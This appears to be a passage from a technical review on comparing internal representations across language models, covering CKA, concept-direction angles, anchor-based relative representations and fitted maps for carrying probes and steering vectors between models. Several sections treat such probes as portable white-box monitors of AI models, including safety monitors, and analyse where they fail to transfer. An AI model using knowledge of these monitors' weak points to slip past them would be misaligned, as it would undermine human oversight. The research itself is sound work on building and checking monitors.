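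The claim that training makes representations diverge is less secure, because it depends on which layers are averaged. Usama and Chang divided each trained model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point, about the same as for untrained models, and 0.274 after it. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Training can also lower CKA by changing the scale of features that both models still contain, a change that would not prevent probes from transferring between them.

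#### Harder questions and higher similarity

Trained models were also more similar on questions that most of them got wrong. The difference was about the same when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They attribute the greater similarity to attention, which a model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Attention was spread more evenly over the text on harder questions, which they argue leaves less room for models to differ. Their evidence for this explanation is a moderate correlation, between −0.41 and −0.48.

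The result is less general than the pooled figures suggest. CKA was higher for hard questions by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in common sense, and it was lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all questions are pooled. Pooling adds differences between the four question formats. Every model can represent these differences, and they may dominate CKA as the large shared feature did in the earlier example.

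#### A shared correctness probe

Usama and Chang also fitted probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly and applied each one to other models. The mean accuracy was 66%, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They take this as evidence that models share information about correctness, but the gain is only about three percentage points, and they don't explain how a probe fitted to activations of one width can be applied to activations of another.

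They then removed the directions that the probes relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. Only 1.5% of answers changed in the original test, which was limited to the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly. In a larger test, using questions that at least ten models had answered correctly, 5.5% changed. They conclude that models encode information about correctness but mostly don't use it to produce answers. However, a model that stores the information in several directions could still use the ones that remain, which would give the same result. The probe may also detect how difficult a question is, which a model would not necessarily need to answer it.

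## Comparing relations instead of coordinates

Rotating a model's activations changes their coordinates but none of the angles between them. If two models differ mainly by a rotation, the angle between the directions for honesty and cruelty should be about the same in both, and so should the angle between the activations for any two texts. Researchers have used this fact in two methods that compare models without fitting a map between them. One compares the angles among many concept directions. The other describes each example by its distances to a fixed set of anchor texts, which also lets researchers use one model's probe on another.

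### Angles among concept directions

Suppose a researcher has fitted directions for the same n concepts in two models. For each model, the researcher puts the cosine between every pair of directions in an n × n matrix. The matrix is symmetric with ones on its diagonal, so only the n(n − 1)/2 values above the diagonal are needed. The researcher then correlates one model's values with the matching values from the other. The models can have different widths because this method never compares a vector from one model with a vector from the other.

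For example, two models might each have directions for honesty, candour and cruelty. In model A, which has width 2, they are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). In model B, which has width 3, they are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, −0.6).

| Pair | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and candour | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honesty and cruelty | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Candour and cruelty | 0.00 | −0.48 |

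The rank correlation between the two columns is 1 because the pairs have the same order in both models. The ordinary correlation is lower, at 0.93, because candour and cruelty are perpendicular in A but partly opposed in B.

If two models' matrices are identical, a single rotation or reflection maps every concept direction in one model to its counterpart in the other (after adding zeros to the shorter vectors if the widths differ), so the directions for those concepts differ only in their coordinates. A poor match is harder to interpret because differences in scale can cause one even when every linear probe in one model has an exact counterpart in the other.

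### 1,036 concepts in three models

Scherbakov and colleagues made this comparison with the mean-difference directions from Feature Stories, their dataset of paired short stories. They used Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,036 concepts, each matrix has 536,130 separate cosines. They compared layers at the same relative depth in the middle third of each model and found strong agreement for all three pairs of models. Agreement between Qwen and Llama increased towards the later layers.

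Related concepts also clustered about equally tightly in each model. The 29 concepts in a group about cooperation and compromise had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.76 in Qwen, 0.71 in Llama and 0.74 in Gemma, compared with about 0.07 for random groups of the same size.

A correlation over the whole matrix can miss a difference in a single concept, because each concept accounts for only 1,035 of the 536,130 values, or 0.2%. If two models' cosines for deception were unrelated but all their other cosines matched, the correlation would still be about 0.998. So Scherbakov and colleagues also compared the concepts one at a time. They listed each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and computed the rank correlation between the lists from two models. The median concept had a correlation of 0.987, averaged over the three pairs of models, and nine in ten concepts were above 0.967.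 The least consistent concepts included problem-solving procedures such as finding an exact closed-form solution (0.868) and working backward from the goal (0.896). Setting boundaries and active listening were both above 0.994.

These high figures are weaker evidence about an individual probe than they seem, because closely related concepts have almost the same list of cosines. In Qwen, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.94, so the comparison would hardly change if the two were swapped in another model.

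The list also depends only on the part of a direction that other concepts share. Scherbakov and colleagues found that six perpendicular directions account for about two thirds of the median concept's squared length. The largest of the six separates approved from disapproved conduct, with earning trust at one end and exploitation at the other. All six have close matches in the other two models. If the remaining third of a concept's squared length lay in a direction that no other concept used, that part could point in an unrelated direction in the second model without changing the list. The cosine between the two aligned directions would then be only 0.67. This is a worst case, because concepts also share many smaller directions.

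Some of the agreement may come from the stories. All three models read the same texts, and the two sides of a pair often use different words. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier based only on word frequencies separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. Concepts with overlapping vocabulary could therefore have similar directions in any model that represents words, regardless of how it represents the concepts.

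Scherbakov and colleagues tested part of this explanation on ten pairs by replacing the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns and recomputing Qwen's directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.78. The most distinctive words are therefore not the main source of most directions, but the test left the rest of the vocabulary in place. A matrix computed from word frequencies alone, or from untrained models, would show how much agreement to expect without any shared understanding of the concepts.

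Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that one of these models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts are near each other. Their results support that conclusion, but don't establish that a particular deception probe would work in another model.

### Distances between texts in five architectures

The same comparison works with texts instead of concepts, as in the representational similarity analysis from the previous section. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*. Four are transformers: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, is a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size rather than using attention.

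They wrote 200 short texts in ten categories and later a second set of 200 to replicate the results. For each text they averaged a layer's activations over all tokens, then computed the cosine distance between every pair of texts.

Their first result shows how averaging can inflate agreement. When they compared the average activations of the ten categories, the mean rank correlation between models was 0.914. Much of this came from computer code and non-English text, whose activations are far from those of the other categories in every model. Without those two categories the correlation was 0.808, and shuffling the category labels still gave 0.627 on average. They therefore compared the distances between the 160 individual texts in the other eight categories, where shuffling gives a correlation of about zero.

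At the last layer, the mean rank correlation over the ten pairs of models was 0.64 on the first set and 0.65 on the second. In the middle of the network, it was 0.33 to 0.45. The embeddings, which are the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer, had the highest correlations, 0.90 and 0.93, but these reflect little more than which words the texts share. At the last layer, Mamba agreed less with the transformers than they did with one another, but three quarters of the way through the network it agreed with them about as well as they did with one another.

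The models may contain similar information in the middle layers despite their low agreement there. Gabriel and colleagues also fitted linear maps between pairs of models and tested whether a mapped activation was closest to the other model's activation for the same text. With 32 candidates, guessing would succeed 3% of the time. In the middle layers, the maps succeeded 56 to 67% of the time, compared with 26 to 40% for a method that reduced each model's activations to 100 dimensions and then only rotated them. At the last layer, the rotation method did better, succeeding 91 to 93% of the time compared with 82 to 85% for the linear maps.

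Uneven scale across directions is a likely reason for the difference. In the middle layers of the four transformers, two directions contain at least 98% of the variance when the categories are pooled. Cosine distances therefore depend mostly on those two directions, and two models can differ in them while being similar in much of the rest.

### Describing examples by distances to anchors

Concept matrices show whether two models arrange concepts alike but give no way to run one model's probe on another. Anchors do. Moschella and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 under the name relative representations. They chose a fixed set of k anchor examples, ran them through each model, and replaced the activation h(x) of any example x with its similarities to the anchors:

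r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))].

Here a₁ to a_k are the anchors and s is a measure such as cosine similarity. The list has k numbers regardless of the model's width, and the j-th number always corresponds to the same anchor.

Suppose an example has the activation (3, 4) in one model and the two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The example's cosine similarities with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. If a second model's activations are the first model's rotated by 90 degrees, the example becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the cosine similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8. A probe that takes these two numbers as input gives the example the same score in both models.

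A probe on anchor similarities is closely related to an ordinary linear probe. If it gives weight w_j to the cosine with anchor j, its score is

Σ_j w_j cos(h, a_j) = (h/|h|) · Σ_j w_j a_j/|a_j|,

where a_j now stands for the anchor's activation. This is a linear probe on the activation scaled to length one, and its direction is a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. Moving the probe to a new model keeps the weights and substitutes the new model's anchor activations. Transfer therefore tests whether the same mixture of texts points towards the property in both models.

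#### Using all layers at once

A researcher who uses activations from one layer still has to decide which layers of two models correspond. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, but models can represent the same property most clearly at very different depths, as Manek found for evaluation awareness within the Qwen 2.5 family. Trying every pair of layers and keeping the most similar pair raises the similarity expected by chance. Labelled examples from the new model could guide the choice, but not if the method is meant for cases where no such examples exist.

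Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the choice by joining all the layers before measuring any distance. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw 300 or 600 anchors from the training texts.
2. Run each model on the anchors and join the activations from all its layers into one long vector per anchor. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of width 4,096, the vector has 131,072 numbers.
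3. Build the same kind of vector for each text to be scored, and compute its angle with every anchor.
4. Fit a logistic probe to these angles, using labelled texts from the source model.
5. Run the new model on the anchors, compute the angles for its texts, and apply the probe without refitting it.

The new model needs no labels, and its number of layers doesn't matter because its joined vectors are compared only with each other. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of their dot products at each layer, so even rotating each layer differently would not change the angles between them.

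Bakker and Louizos join the layers without rescaling them, so the layers with the largest activations count most. These are usually the later ones, since each layer adds to the residual stream. The method therefore avoids choosing a layer explicitly but still weights the layers implicitly, and this weighting may differ between models. It did about as well as anchored probes on single layers chosen with validation data from the source models.

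### Transfer with and without anchors

Bakker and Louizos tested probes on three kinds of task. In the trivia tasks, a model reads a multiple-choice question, and the probe predicts either the letter the model will choose or the letter of the correct answer. The questions come from TruthfulQA, SciQ's science questions, and the general-knowledge part of MMLU. In the safety task, each model replies to prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets, and the probe predicts whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the reply unsafe. In the mathematics task, the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be correct.

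Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B allow a direct test of raw transfer because they have the same width and number of layers. Bakker and Louizos applied ordinary probes from layer 25 of each model to the other. Across all trivia tasks and both directions, the mean AUROC was 0.480, compared with 0.940 with anchors. The 0.940 mean includes the easy task of predicting the model's own choice. For predicting the correct answer alone, the means were 0.444 and 0.887. On the safety data, raw transfer averaged 0.497.

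The raw averages are close to what guessing would give, as expected from the rotation argument. Individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, and many varied widely between repetitions, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

For the wider comparison, Bakker and Louizos used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for trivia and safety, and four models for mathematics. The table gives mean AUROCs for predicting the correct answer to two-choice questions, for safety, and for mathematics. For each target model, the last column uses the source probe that did best on the other source models.

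| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, transferred | Transferred, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

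Replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles reduces accuracy only slightly within a model. Bakker and Louizos report that transfer from the best source keeps, on average, at least 85% of the amount by which same-model AUROC exceeds 0.5 on each task. Safety has the lowest average, at 85%, which drops to about 77% without selecting the best source.

AUROC also understates the loss for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe BeaverTails replies, same-model anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe replies, while transferred probes caught 55%.

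Joining layers may matter more than using anchors when a single model changes. Bakker and Louizos fitted probes for unsafe prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary single-layer probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUROC on average. Anchored single-layer probes did worse, losing 0.065 to 0.130, but anchored probes that joined six layers lost at most 0.012.

### Failures where the property stayed decodable

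Some transferred probes failed on models whose own probes worked well. This could be because the two models represent the property differently, or because the source probe learned something other than the property.

#### TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, the mean AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Transfer was worst to Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from all five other models scored near or below chance on it, with a mean AUROC of 0.464, although its own probe remained strong. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, answering 55.8% correctly. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes transferred to it was 0.976.

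A simple explanation is that transferred probes detect the letter the model is about to choose rather than the correct one. Probes that predict a model's choice transfer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 from the best source. If the model is usually right, a probe for its choice is also a good probe for the correct answer. The six models answered 95.8% of SciQ questions correctly, 87.4% of MMLU and 68.8% of TruthfulQA, and the transfer results rank the datasets in the same order. For a model that is right 56% of the time, such a probe would be close to guessing.

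A model's own probe can do better because it learns from labelled TruthfulQA questions. It could pick up information about the correct answer that the model doesn't use, or cues in the wording of the benchmark's true and false options. Either would explain why changing the dataset lowered performance as much as changing the model. Anchored probes trained on SciQ and tested on TruthfulQA within the same model reached only 0.740.

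Bakker and Louizos similarly suggest that the best same-model probes use brittle features. When they shortened the prompt, the AUROC of same-model anchored probes for the correct answer fell by 0.081 on average, while that of transferred probes changed by only 0.011. Scoring the probes only on questions that the target model answers wrongly would show whether they detect the correct answer or the letter the model chose, because the two differ on those questions.

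The same explanation fits a test on Llama models of different sizes, which used MMLU questions from all subjects. A probe trained on a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on a model with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. A probe trained on the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one, whose own probe scored 0.682. If the small model often chooses the wrong answer, a probe that accurately detects its choice will do poorly at identifying the correct answer.

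#### Mathematics on GPT-OSS

Probes for whether a solution will be correct transferred poorly to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 0.524, while a probe fitted on that model scored 0.787. Bakker and Louizos mention as a possible cause that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its weights. This can't be a general obstacle to transfer, since trivia probes for the correct answer averaged 0.944 on the same model.

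Differences in the text may be a better explanation than differences in architecture. In the trivia tasks, every model reads the same question and the probe uses the activation just before the answer, but in the mathematics task, the probe uses activations from text each model wrote itself. GPT-OSS ran with a medium reasoning setting, so its first 128 tokens probably contain preliminary reasoning, whereas the source models are more likely to start with a worked solution. Running GPT-OSS on a partial solution written by one of the other models would distinguish between the two explanations.

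Where correctness probes do transfer, they may detect which kinds of problem are hard for most models. Gabriel and colleagues found that a question's position in their shared space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and correctly answered 21 of 24 factual ones, so the position may have reflected only the type of question. Among the factual questions alone, they could no longer detect a relationship, although three wrong answers are too few to rule one out.

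#### Safety probes that transfer one way

On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama reached only 0.429. A mismatch between the two models' anchor distances is unlikely to be the cause, because it would be the same in both directions. The cause is probably what Mistral's probe learned. About 12% of Mistral's replies were unsafe, compared with 2 to 7% for the other models. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, as Bakker and Louizos point out, but Mistral may also produce different kinds of unsafe replies.

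Safety results on newer models are too noisy to interpret in detail. Transfer from BeaverTails to GPT-OSS scored 0.575, with a standard error of 0.126, compared with 0.852 for GPT-OSS's own probe. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS's replies were unsafe, so each test set of 200 had about three unsafe replies.

#### Anchor geometry as a predictor

Bakker and Louizos measured how well pairs of models agree on the distances among the anchors, a natural candidate for predicting these failures without labels. On the safety data, this agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with the AUROC of transfer, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.256. Linear CKA didn't predict transfer reliably either.

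The anchor distances do contain shared structure. In another test, Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of the 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Accuracy was higher within a model family than across families, where it was 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat. Probes that used the recovered matching reached a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.832 with the true matching and 0.548 with a random one. Most wrong matches were therefore close enough for the probe to work, probably because they paired anchors with similar content.

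### Ten behavioural axes in five model families

Anchors can also describe directions. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) computed mean-difference directions for ten contrasts, which they call behavioural axes. The contrasts include harmful versus harmless requests, positive versus negative sentiment, and mathematics versus other questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, one from each of five families.

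In each model, they took the last-token activations of 300 anchor prompts at one layer, subtracted their average, and scaled each to length one. They then described each direction by the list of its cosines with the 300 anchors. The cosine between two such lists measures how well directions from different models agree.

For the same axis, the mean cosine was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four. The 0.79 is somewhat inflated because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families on the same axis. Choosing layers this way also requires labelled examples from every model, although they present the method as needing none from a new model.

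To test detection, they trained logistic probes on the anchor coordinates of four models and applied them to the fifth, holding out each model in turn. One set of probes separated the two sides of each axis. Another classifier predicted which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to, where chance accuracy was 0.10.

| Held-out model | Mean AUROC over ten axes | Ten-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.83 |
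| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The choice of layer matters little for these results. Using the layer at five eighths of each model's depth gave a mean AUROC of 0.907 over all five families, about the same as using the chosen layers. The number of anchors also matters little. On Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.952 with 75 anchors and 0.959 with 600.

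Some axes are easy to separate because their two sides come from different datasets. The mathematics axis contrasts GSM8K, a set of word problems, with questions from another benchmark, and the toxicity axis contrasts online comments with news articles. A probe could separate these by format or topic, and both axes have a mean AUROC of 1.00 on the four aligned families. Scores are lower where both sides come from one dataset, at 0.95 for harmful requests, 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for anger against joy. In a harder test on new benchmarks, the probe for harmful requests reached 0.96 on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 0.81 on JailbreakBench.

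#### Why Gemma fell outside the cluster

Kim and Han describe Gemma's deviation but don't test what causes it. The deviation varies by axis. Gemma's direction for mathematics had a cosine of about 0.62 with those of the other models, while the cosines for factual questions and science were slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.14.

Gemma probably doesn't organise concepts in a fundamentally different way. Scherbakov and colleagues used the same instruction-tuned Gemma model as Kim and Han and found that its concept angles closely matched those of Qwen and Llama. They averaged activations over many story tokens, whereas Kim and Han used only the last token of each prompt, which may explain the different results. Anchor coordinates also worked for transfer from Gemma to another model. With Gemma as the only source, probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, close to the 0.94 of probes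 from Llama.

Part of the failure looks like a shift in Gemma's anchor coordinates. The probe for mathematics ranked Gemma's prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the ten-way classifier labelled only 1% of the mathematics prompts correctly. It did well only on harmful requests and, to a lesser extent, science. A classifier can fail this way when all its inputs shift together, even if their order stays the same.

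A shift can't explain the poor rankings on other axes, such as 0.56 for science and 0.59 for emotion. A few coordinates with very large values could cause both problems, because they would dominate every cosine with the anchors. This is plausible because Sadeghi and Becker found far larger variances in a Gemma model than in a Llama model. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the anchors would test this explanation without requiring labels.

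## Carrying probes between models through fitted maps

Another way to use one model's probe on a second model is to fit a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, then translate the probe through it. A fitted map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can correct differences in scale that a rotation can't. But this flexibility makes a successful transfer harder to interpret, because a flexible enough map can connect models that have little in common.

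### Fitting the map

An affine map from model A to model B predicts B's activation on a text, h_B, as Fh_A + f, where h_A is A's activation on the same text, F is a matrix and f is a constant vector. Ridge regression chooses F and f to minimise

Σ |h_B − Fh_A − f|² + α‖F‖_F²,

where the sum runs over texts that both models have read and α sets the penalty on large weights. If each model's average activation is subtracted first, the solution is F = C_BA(C_AA + αI)⁻¹, where C_BA is the sum of h_B·h_Aᵀ over all texts and C_AA is the sum of h_A·h_Aᵀ.

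The penalty matters because the map has so many weights. With Llama-3.1-8B as A, predicting each coordinate of B takes 4,096 weights. If the activations along one of A's principal components have a total squared size of s, the penalty multiplies that component's weights by s/(s + α). This shrinks the weights nearly to zero when s is much smaller than α and leaves them almost unchanged when s is much larger. Researchers usually choose α by checking predictions on texts left out of the fit.

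The texts can be ordinary sentences with no labels for the property the probe detects. The researcher also fits a reverse map, which predicts h_A as Gh_B + g. G is generally not the inverse of F, even for models of equal width. For example, if each model had a single coordinate with variance 1 and the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, both maps would multiply by about 0.5, whereas the inverse of F would multiply by about 2.

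### Two transfer rules

Steering vectors and probes need different rules. Adding a steering vector v to A's activation changes the prediction for B by

(F(h_A + v) + f) − (Fh_A + f) = Fv.

The constant f cancels, so a steering vector moves forward through F.

A probe w can only score A's activations. To use it on B, the researcher first estimates A's activation from B's and then applies the probe:

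w·(Gh_B + g) = (Gᵀw)·h_B + w·g.

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The probe for B is therefore Gᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w.

Confusing the two rules can make equivalent models appear to disagree. Suppose A's activation is (x, y) and B's is (10x, 0.1y), and A's probe is (1, 1), which gives the score x + y. The correct probe for B is (0.1, 10), because 0.1 · 10x + 10 · 0.1y = x + y. Moving the probe forward like a steering vector would instead give (10, 0.1), whose score of 100x + 0.01y barely depends on y. The cosine between the two B probes is only 0.02, since their dot product is 2 and each has a squared length of 100.01.

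The opposite mistake is just as serious. Adding (0.1, 10) to B's activation is equivalent to adding (0.01, 100) to A's, which changes y but hardly changes x. If the map is a rotation, its transpose is its inverse, so the two rules give the same vector.

The probe rule also has a simple interpretation. With ridge regression and centred activations,

Gᵀw = (C_BB + αI)⁻¹ Σ h_B(w·h_A).

The carried probe is exactly the vector that ridge regression would give for predicting A's probe score from B's activations. Carrying a probe through the map is therefore the same as training a new probe on B to reproduce the old one's scores. This can succeed even if the map predicts most of A's activation poorly, as long as it predicts that one score well. The result still depends on the texts used to fit the map. If nearly all the sentences are true, A's truthfulness scores vary mostly for other reasons, such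 as topic, and the new probe partly learns to predict that variation.

### Probes and steering vectors in three model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a layer about 44% of the way through each model. They used 5,882 TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They fitted directions on about half of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

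They varied the constant λ in the regularised Fisher discriminant, (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, whose direction approaches that of the mean difference δ as λ grows. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, to make settings comparable between models.

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared steering directions at equal side effects. They adjusted each direction's strength until it changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small KL divergence. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability gap between the correct answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive versus negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

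The best probes had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ. The contrast between probing and steering was most extreme in Gemma, where the mean difference was a poor probe (AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but still steered the model.

#### Transfer results

The researchers fitted maps for all six ordered pairs of models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts and used another 3,200 to choose α. They then carried each model's probe and mean difference into the other two models.

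The table shows how much of the target model's own performance the carried directions retained. For probes, this is the carried probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same quantity for the target's own probe. For steering, it is the effect of the carried mean difference divided by the effect of the target's own. The wrong-rule column shows results for probes that the researchers moved forward as if they were steering vectors.

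| Property | From → to | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Probe, rotation only | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama → Qwen | 81% | 62% | 80% | 64% |
| | Llama → Gemma | 89% | 10% | 89% | 44% |
| | Qwen → Llama | 83% | 74% | 83% | 54% |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 10% | 90% | 53% |
| | Gemma → Llama | 91% | 83% | 93% | 62% |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 87% | 90% | 69% |
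| Sentiment | Llama → Qwen | 89% | 84% | 95% | 93% |
| | Llama → Gemma | 86% | −10% | 57% | 72% |
| | Qwen → Llama | 91% | 86% | 95% | 65% |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 91% | 17% | 76% | 70% |
| | Gemma → Llama | 91% | 86% | 93% | 70% |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 91% | 85% | 93% | 81% |

With the correct rule, carried probes retained 81 to 91% of above-chance AUROC. Steering retained 44 to 93%, less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. A probe for truthfulness or sentiment can therefore move between model families without labelled examples from the new model, with a moderate loss of performance.

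The wrong rule failed whenever Gemma was the target. Gemma's activations are far larger than the other models' at these layers, and its mean difference lies mostly along directions that carry little information about either property. A probe moved forward into Gemma probably weights those directions heavily, as the forward-moved probe did with the first coordinate in the two-coordinate example. Sadeghi and Becker also tested the reverse mistake, carrying Gemma's mean difference into the other models by the probe rule. It had almost no steering effect (−13 to 7%), compared with 62 to 81% by the steering rule.

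#### How much the comparison shows

AUROC makes the probes look better than they are, because the target models' own probes score close to the maximum of 1. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 loses a third of its separation D, its AUROC falls only to 0.88, which is still 82% retained. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation instead, the carried probes retained 65 to 79%. In 9 of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness, this was still more than steering retained.

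Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call a property shared if a ratio was at least 80% and weakly shared if it was below 50%. By these criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the ratio for steering fell between the two thresholds. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma met the criteria for a shared probe without shared steering, and two sentiment cases met the criteria for sharing both. The twelve cases involve just three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight of them.

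The gap between probes and steering may come partly from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A poor map probably harms steering more, because a carried steering vector depends on the map getting a whole displacement right, while a carried probe only requires it to predict one score. The choice of direction also matters. When the λ = 10τ direction replaced the mean difference, steering for truthfulness retained nearly 100% in three of the six cases and 40 to 50% in the others.

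A third property gave a similar result with less of a ceiling effect. The researchers asked each model 4,000 factual questions, six times each, and fitted probes to predict whether none of its six answers would be correct. The labels differed between models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Carried probes still retained 89 to 96% of above-chance AUROC, or 82 to 92% of the separation, while steering retained 30 to 79%. For most questions that a model never answered correctly, it had declined to answer, so these probes may mainly detect that a model is about to say it doesn't know.

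#### Cosines after mapping

The maps also allow comparisons between directions that have no meaningful raw cosine. In 10 of the 12 cases for truthfulness and sentiment, the cosine between the carried mean difference and the target model's own was between 0.53 and 0.81. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap between these values and 1, since the data included thousands of labelled answers and a thousand labelled reviews, but poor map fit on these texts could.

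The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02. Both still steered Gemma at least 70% as strongly as its own vector did. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a vector can point away from it overall and still share the part that affects the model's behaviour. So even after alignment, a low cosine between mean differences doesn't establish that two models represent a property differently.

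### Transfer between sizes of one family

Other researchers have fitted maps between smaller and larger models from the same family, which usually share a tokenizer and similar training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

Model stitching runs a text through the first layers of one model, maps the resulting activations into a second model, and runs the second model's remaining layers on the result. If the stitched model still predicts text well, the second model can use the first one's activations. Chen and colleagues fitted maps in both directions on general web text. They minimised each map's squared error, plus a penalty for the two maps failing to undo each other.

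The next table shows the average loss on new text, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Stitched, small to large | Stitched, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

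Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and limited by the smaller model of each pair. This fits GPT-2 small to medium well, but in every other case the stitched model did clearly worse than either original. The loss of 3.28 for Gemma means the stitched model typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the 2B model alone gave it.

The mapped activations still contained nearly all the information the 2B model needed. When the researchers mapped the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back, the 2B model's loss was 2.53, almost unchanged. But the 9B model's later layers couldn't make full use of the mapped activations. A probe could therefore carry over well between two models even where one model's layers can't work properly with the other's activations.

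#### Probes and steering vectors

Chen and colleagues used the same two transfer rules. On eight text-classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and carried to Pythia-160m had about the same average accuracy as a probe trained on Pythia-160m. The researchers also carried probes that read only a few sparse autoencoder features. These probes worked on most datasets but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages until refitted.

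Steering vectors transferred much less consistently. Vectors that make Gemma respond in a particular language were carried between the 2B and 9B models, and success was measured as the share of 163 prompts that received a response in that language. The German vector carried from the 2B to the 9B model succeeded on 83% of prompts, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. For French, the carried vector did far better than the model's own, at 69% against 9%, so a model's own steering vector isn't always a good standard for judging a carried one.

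Carried vectors tended to work better for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps, probably because the maps are inaccurate for kinds of text that rarely appear in that data. This matters for safety probes, because ordinary web text may contain few examples of the behaviour a probe should detect, such as a model deceiving its user. Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they carried vectors for following formatting instructions, and they suspected a similar problem. Those vectors came from chat prompts, whose special formatting tokens did not occur in the fitting text.

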